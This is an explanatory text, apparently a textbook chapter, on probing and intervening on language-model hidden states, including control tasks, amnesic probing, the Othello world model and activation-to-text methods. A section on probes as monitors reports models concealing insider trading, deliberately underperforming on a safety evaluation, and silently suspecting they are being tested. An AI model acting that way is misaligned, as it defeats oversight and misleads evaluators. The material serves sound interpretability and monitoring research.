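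The same paper gives early evidence that a property can become easier to decode without the network having learned anything about it. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights.

### Has the probe learned the task?

A probe for countries may succeed even if the network has computed nothing about countries. If a hidden state merely identifies the Colosseum, a large enough probe can memorise that the Colosseum goes with Italy and the Louvre with France. Testing the probe on landmarks absent from its training data exposes this. Memorisation is harder to avoid in probes for grammar, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

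Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task assigns every distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it for every occurrence, so "love" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags have about the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

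$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers that read the text in both directions. The table shows results for the first layer, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
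| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so most of its extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons in training, was the usual way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

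Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the tag without any representation of grammar.

There are good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with a default guess for unknown words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48%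 on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Because a random tag depends only on the word, a hidden state that identifies the word contributes to the probe's success.

High selectivity doesn't prove that the hidden states encode the property either, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that they do. A probe that detected only the ending "-ly" would find many adverbs and fail on random tags, so it would be selective even if the states didn't represent adverbs as a class.

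Control tasks are most useful when they target a shortcut that the particular probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often than patching in late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position is left to learn. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

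### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe of the right size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) avoid the search by measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

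But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block they both train the same probe on everything sent so far:

$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks and $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ assigns probability $q_{b-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ to $y_i$, the correct label of the hidden state $h_i$. Each label in the first block takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode because no probe has been trained yet.

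Suppose 100 labels with two possible values are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the pattern is simple, a probe trained on those 10 examples might give each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9 (4.6 bits in total), and the next probe might reach 0.99 on the third (0.9 bits). The whole code then takes 15.4 bits. If the probe has to memorise many unrelated cases, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 59.3 bits. With enough data, probes might end up equally accurate in both cases.

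The alternative, a variational code, includes the cost of the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L^{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights $\theta$. It depends on how far their distribution after training, $\beta$, has moved from $\alpha$, the distribution Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimises the total and removes neurons whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

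Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two large hidden layers. The table gives the variational code length in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is the word embedding, which contains no context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
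| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, probably because a real tag can depend on context and a random one never does. But the random tags need a much longer code. The pruned probe kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs, only two were more accurate on the real tags at this layer, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code. The online code led to the same conclusions.

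Code length is the more stable measure, but it doesn't always agree with selectivity. It ranks ELMo's first layer above the second for real tags, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. Both rankings can be right because code length measures the total effort of predicting the tags, while selectivity subtracts what the probe could have achieved by memorising words.

A short code doesn't prove that a network has learned a property, either. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. The online code at the first layer grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits but was still far shorter than the 462,000 bits for the embeddings alone. Even a random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which makes the tags easier to predict.

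### A hidden state cannot contain more than the input

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If probing measures how much information hidden states contain about a property, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property $T$ in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state $R$ is known. For two equally likely countries, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe that gives the right country a probability of 0.9 every time leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the state contains at least 0.85 bits about the country. A probe can only establish a lower bound, because a better one might leave less uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the state encoding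 the property.

Their next step makes the whole enterprise look pointless. A network computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$, and processing can't add information about $T$, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$$

If $R$ stands for the states at all positions and no two sentences produce the same states, one could in principle recover the sentence from $R$. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the two quantities are equal. In that case, we know without running an experiment that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

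Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for decoder-only Transformers with smooth activation functions: with random starting weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final hidden state at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no identical states at any layer they checked.

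Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm starts at the first position and tries tokens until the network produces the recorded state, then moves to the next position. Using the states of a single layer of GPT-2 small, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error. They conclude that if a probe fails to find something the prompt determines, the information is still in the hidden state.

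### Why ease of decoding matters

The mathematics is correct, but few people use probes to measure the total amount of information in a hidden state. Alain and Bengio had already considered the data-processing inequality in 2016. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person notice the lion in time to run. In their view, a network's layers put information into an easy-to-use form, so the total amount is the wrong thing to measure.

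Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They limit the observer to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the property $T$ that remains when the best predictor in the family $\mathcal V$ has access to the hidden state $R$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the best predictor has no access to $R$. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that encrypting a text can reduce its usable information, and that usable information equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function.

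Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information, and probing is supposed to detect this kind of increase. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they are the same. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe can only give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0. A feed-forward block with two neurons can compute the absolute value of the entries' sum, which is 2 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. Once the block adds this number to the residual stream as a third entry, a linear probe can decode the answer, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

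Linear probes are a reasonable choice for a Transformer because its attention heads and feed-forward blocks also begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. If a linear probe can decode a property, later layers could extract it in a single step, but testing whether they do requires an intervention.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of decoding is worth studying and call for a rigorous definition of it. Their comparison of multilingual BERT's hidden states with fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, shows why. They trained 50 probes for each estimate. In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. In Turkish, the uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By their theory,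 BERT's states can't contain less information than the word alone, so where BERT did worse, the information must have been harder for the probes to learn from limited data.

### Predicting features that people list

Even a fair measure of decodability needs the right baseline. Psychologists compile feature norms by asking people to list the properties of things, for instance that a raven is a bird. Researchers often predict these features from word embeddings and take success as evidence that the embeddings contain the knowledge. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tests this practice, and *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the results again as part of a wider critique of interpretability methods.

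The embeddings come from layer 0 of BERT, so they contain no context. The McRae norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 features, with about 13 features per noun. F1@10 is based on the ten features with the highest predicted values for each noun, and combines the share of those ten that are correct with the share of the noun's features that they include. The Buchanan norms are a larger collection of the same type. The Binder norms contain ratings on 62 scales, so the table gives a rank correlation for them instead.

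| What the method had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| True features, predicted from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

For the McRae and Buchanan norms, shuffling gives each word the same number of features as before but picks them at random. The last row is a ceiling, which is low for McRae partly because 67% of the features belong to only one noun, so a method can't learn them from other nouns.

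True features scored 0.25 and shuffled features 0.10, and the gap is similar or larger for the other norms. These figures don't support Abdelhalim and colleagues' statement that shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as true ones. They do show that 0.01 is a misleading baseline. Some of the score comes from the structure of the data, so a fair comparison is with 0.10. The gap of 0.15 is evidence that the embeddings contain some information about the true features.

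In another, more damaging test, they replaced each noun's hypernyms, the categories it belongs to, with random ones, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building. F1@10 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A large drop was unlikely, because the swap changes only three features for a raven, while the average noun has 13. But since the overall score barely changes when the categories are random, it can't support the claim that embeddings encode categories.

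Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every rating in the Binder norms with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. These meaningless values were almost as predictable as the real ratings, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.74. This is probably because the ranking these values give the scales depends only on the length of the word, so one typical ranking fits most words fairly well. When the researchers checked whether the predictions preserved which words are similar to each other, the real ratings did clearly better (0.56 against 0.30). They conclude that such methods detect similarity between words, not individual properties.

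### Reconstructing the state from the features

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a speech model, and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This doesn't show that the speaker accounts for more of the hidden states, because the two tasks have different numbers of labels and aren't equally difficult.

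Correlated properties are another problem. A probe for grammatical categories may rely on word identity, since many words belong to a single category. *Conditional probing* (2021) deals with this by giving the probe a baseline $B$, such as the word itself, and measuring what the hidden state adds:

$$\text{added usable information} = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$$

Shen and colleagues handle several properties at once by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a list of known features, such as the word's meaning, its part of speech and its place in the sentence's grammatical structure. They measure the share of the variation in the states that the regression fails to explain:

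$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total squared variation in the states and $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the squared error that remains. Then they remove one group of features and refit the regression. The increase in UV is what that group contributes beyond all the others.

Suppose the unexplained variance (UV) is 0.50 with all features, 0.70 without word identity, 0.52 without grammar and 0.85 without either. Word identity then uniquely explains 0.20 of the variance and grammar 0.02. Removing both raises UV by 0.35, so either group can explain another 0.13 equally well. An ordinary probe for grammar could do very well by using that overlap, although grammar explains almost nothing beyond word identity.

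In BERT, grammar did contribute something beyond word meaning. UV rose when Shen and colleagues removed the grammatical features but kept word meaning in the regression, so word meaning can't fully explain why earlier probes could decode grammar. Removing word meaning had a larger effect.

In the speech models, a feature could be decodable yet contribute little. In the ordinary wav2vec2 model, sounds and acoustic features contributed more than the speaker, even though the speaker was easy to decode. Shen and colleagues also trained a version to identify speakers. In its top layers, UV was close to 1 when the speaker's identity was left out and barely rose when the speech sounds were left out. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers more accurately than guessing the most common sound.

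The encoding probe makes it possible to compare features, but a group with more numbers can explain more variation just because it is larger. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 numbers that represent word meaning to 25, the group's contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. They therefore trust comparisons of the same features across models more than comparisons between features. A feature with a small contribution may still matter to the network, since a later layer may depend heavily on a direction in which the states vary little.

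## Information that is present and information that is used

A probe trained on the hidden states of layer 8 would be just as accurate if every later layer were deleted, so its success can't show that those layers use the property. If the probe fails, later layers may still use the property, because they may extract it with an operation that this kind of probe can't perform. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change either the task it learns or the hidden states themselves.

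### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on 69,652 sentence pairs, selected from a large dataset, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help the network pick the right answer. They trained another network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both for the tense of new sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, where guessing would give 50%.

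| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across the four types of network tested, the largest gap was 2.6 percentage points. Much of the decodable information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the network that averages its states, which is still above chance. Whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

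An artificial task rules out pretrained vectors as the only cause. Each input was a pair of "sentences" made of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on whether they started with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about the c and did the main task equally well. Apparently, training does little to remove useless information when the network has room for it. The study didn't include Transformers, but the effect could easily be stronger in them, since the residual stream keeps information by default.

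### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, changed the hidden states. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, they reasoned, it should predict worse once that information is gone. They trained a linear probe for the property and subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

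After this step, the dot product of $w$ with every state is zero, so that probe can no longer detect the property. But a new probe may find it along another direction, so they repeated the step until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they used BERT's output layer to predict each word from its altered final state. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

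BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. The last two columns show its accuracy after removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
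| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase much better than guessing, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

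The result for phrases applies only to the final state. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. In the version with hidden words, removing information about these boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. A property therefore may not matter most in the layer where it is easiest to decode.

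The first row of the table is much weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions. Removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average state with that label and the average state without it. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use and distorts the states less than repeated removal does. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the random control in parentheses.

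| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In this replication, the original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. The gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, did more damage than random removal for all three, but their effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 percentage points with the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Grammatical relations also appear to matter more than the 45 parts of speech with the original method, but less with the other two. The results still support the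 conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but estimates of how much it uses them depend heavily on the removal method.

### When a probe's direction is the wrong one to change

Even a clean removal can give the wrong answer. Suppose a hidden state has three entries. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The second is a copy of the first, and the third is always 0 on ordinary text. The next layer adds the first and third entries and favours a singular verb if the result is positive.

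A probe that reads only the second entry is always right. Removing the probe's direction changes nothing, because the next layer doesn't read that entry. The network uses the other copy of the subject's number, but an experimenter might wrongly conclude from this result that it ignores the number. Repeated removal would find both copies, which is the reason to repeat it despite the damage.

Steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the state, can mislead in the opposite way. A probe with the direction (0, 1, 1) is also always right, since the third entry is always 0 on ordinary text. Subtracting twice this direction from the singular state (1, 1, 0) gives (1, −1, −2), and the next layer's result falls from 1 to −1, the same value as for a plural subject. The experimenter would conclude that the network reads the subject's number along the probe's direction. But the entire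 effect came from the third entry, which never contains the subject's number on ordinary text.

Removing one property may also remove part of another that is correlated with it. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the network and retraining its output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

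### A board-game model that passed the test

Interventions can also strongly support a probe's findings. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one enemy disc, which then changes colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

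Li and colleagues then tried to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at layer 7. The same kind of probe had an error of 26% on a network with random weights, so the probe's size can't explain its success.

To test whether the model uses this board, they chose one square, changed its colour to get an altered board $B'$, and adjusted the hidden state until the probe reported $B'$. Each adjustment followed the gradient of the probe's error $\mathcal L$:

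$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(\mathrm{probe}(h),\, B')}{\partial h}$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Changing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also use information about the old board. The best results came from adjusting the newest position at every layer from the fourth to the last. If $B'$ had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's nine most probable moves and counted the errors. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention, when the model was still predicting moves for the old board, to 0.12 with it.

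"Emergent World Representations" also tested Othello boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Editing the model's activations to represent these boards reduced the average number of errors in its predicted legal moves from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occur in a game, so this is very good evidence that it works out legal moves from the board that the probe decodes.

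The linear probes failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so no single direction can stand for "black". The first linear probe's results alone might have led a reader to conclude that the model has no usable board. With the right labels, adding one vector per layer could change a disc's colour, with 0.10 errors on average.

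The model also seems to have a way of predicting moves that doesn't rely on its internal representation of the board. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect the model uses a shortcut, since nearly every empty square may be legal late in the game. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

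### Reading hidden states as words

The Othello probes worked because the researchers knew to look for the state of the board's 64 squares. Nobody has a complete list of what to look for in a large language model. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 translate hidden states into words instead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives a hidden state in place of a word embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training minimises the error of the round trip:

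$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\big\| h - R(V(h)) \big\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Both first train on summaries written by another model. Without this step, the text sometimes became garbled. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the states.

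Training the verbaliser uses gradients, but the method never measures how the original model's output responds to the hidden state. The verbaliser is in effect a very large probe whose labels aren't fixed in advance. Training rewards it for describing whatever information is present in the state, whether or not later layers use that information. It may also infer things that the state doesn't contain, which is a more serious version of the worry that a probe has learned the task itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain invented details about the text. Broad themes and claims that recur at several positions were more reliable.

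They did test a few descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a hidden state from each version and added the difference between the two to the real state. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time. In another test, they asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than steering with a random vector did. That effect was fragile, and the setup didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

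Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. This supports the descriptions, but it isn't an intervention on the model's internal state.

Gradients are essential to the second method, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in a hidden state affects the final states at the same position and all later ones. They average these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

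$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{j}^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right], \quad j \ge i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_i^\ell)\big)$$

Here $U$ again produces the logits, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of the words that such a state tends to make the model output, now or later. Like gradient attribution, the lens uses the derivative of an output, but it starts from an internal state and averages over many texts. It therefore captures a direction's average effect, which may differ from its effect in the current prompt.

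Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, so the researchers can swap two words in a hidden state without changing the rest. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word never appears in the text. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

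The same paper demonstrates the difference between presence and use unusually directly. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in a language that the text never named, and the lens showed the language's name about equally often in four different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped that name for another, for example "Spanish" for "French". Asked to name the language, the model now said "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into a Spanish text. The swap covered only the words of the question, so the model may have read the language directly from the passage. Even so, the name the lens showed at the question had no effect on those two tasks.

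The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In text with fixed-width lines, Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the line's length. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer.

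Gurnee and colleagues use the term "workspace" for the set of states that the lens can read, after a theory of how the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They also tested ordinary probes. For each unstated intermediate step, such as "China", they built a probe direction by taking the average state for that step and subtracting the average over all the intermediate steps. They then split the direction into a part made of lens directions, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also held the lens part at its original values. Most of what a probe's direction contains may therefore have little to do with the behaviour it seems to explain.

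### Probes as monitors

A company that uses a probe to detect whether its model is deceiving a user may not need to know whether later layers use the direction the probe has found. It needs the probe to flag deception and nothing else, so it should judge the probe by its error rate on the kind of data it will be used on. Ravichander and colleagues similarly limited their criticism, noting that probes can still show what information a representation contains for some later purpose, however the information got there.

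In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple material, such as answers the model gave under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in less familiar situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

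The false-alarm rate is one reason for caution. If 100 out of a million conversations were deceptive, a probe with these rates would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A second check could separate the harmless conversations from the deceptive ones if it were practical to run on every flagged conversation.

Natural language autoencoders can serve as monitors too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, reading 50 random tokens per transcript. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned the suspicion. On a test involving blackmail, however, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's output did, probably because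 the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Reading every token would require generating about 500 tokens per hidden state, whereas a linear probe needs only a dot product.

Whether the model uses the information a probe decodes matters when the probe is applied under new conditions. A deception probe may have learned to detect the topics in its deceptive training examples, in which case it will miss deception about other topics. The probe is more likely to work in new situations if the model needs the decoded information to deceive. Before the probe is used in those situations, an intervention can provide evidence that the model needs this information.

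## Why the same readings fit different algorithms

We may know that a network uses some piece of information without knowing how the network computed it. The algorithm matters because two algorithms that agree on short inputs may fail differently on longer ones. Computing the parity of four bits is a small enough task that we can compare algorithms for it by hand. A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and parity 0 otherwise, so the parity of 1011 is 1.

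At least three algorithms compute it:

1. Bit by bit: keep a running parity and flip it at every 1.
2. In pairs: find the parity of the first two bits and of the last two, then check whether the results differ.
3. By counting: add up the ones, then check whether the total is odd.

| Algorithm | Intermediate results for 1011 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bit by bit | 1, then 1, then 0 | 1 |
| In pairs | 1 (from 10) and 0 (from 11) | 1 |
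| By counting | 3 | 1 |

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Transformer could use any of these algorithms. With one layer per bit, it can update a running parity as a recurrent network does. It can also combine the parities of neighbouring blocks, which takes a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Counting takes a single layer, in which attention adds up the bits and the feed-forward block checks whether the total is odd. Counting works because parity, unlike the positions of shuffled objects, doesn't depend on order. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows that a one-layer Transformer can also go bit by bit if it writes out intermediate results as tokens. Liu and colleagues trained shallow Transformers on many tasks of this type and found that they learned shortcuts, which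 did poorly on lengths absent from training.

### The gradients of a product

Suppose the network receives each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The product of the four inputs is then −1 if the parity is odd and +1 if it is even:

$$F = z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4$$

The gradient with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2 z_3 z_4$. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the derivative at the point $\alpha z$ is $\alpha^3 z_2 z_3 z_4$, so the score is

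$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = z_1 \int_0^1 \alpha^3 z_2 z_3 z_4\, d\alpha = \frac{F}{4}$$

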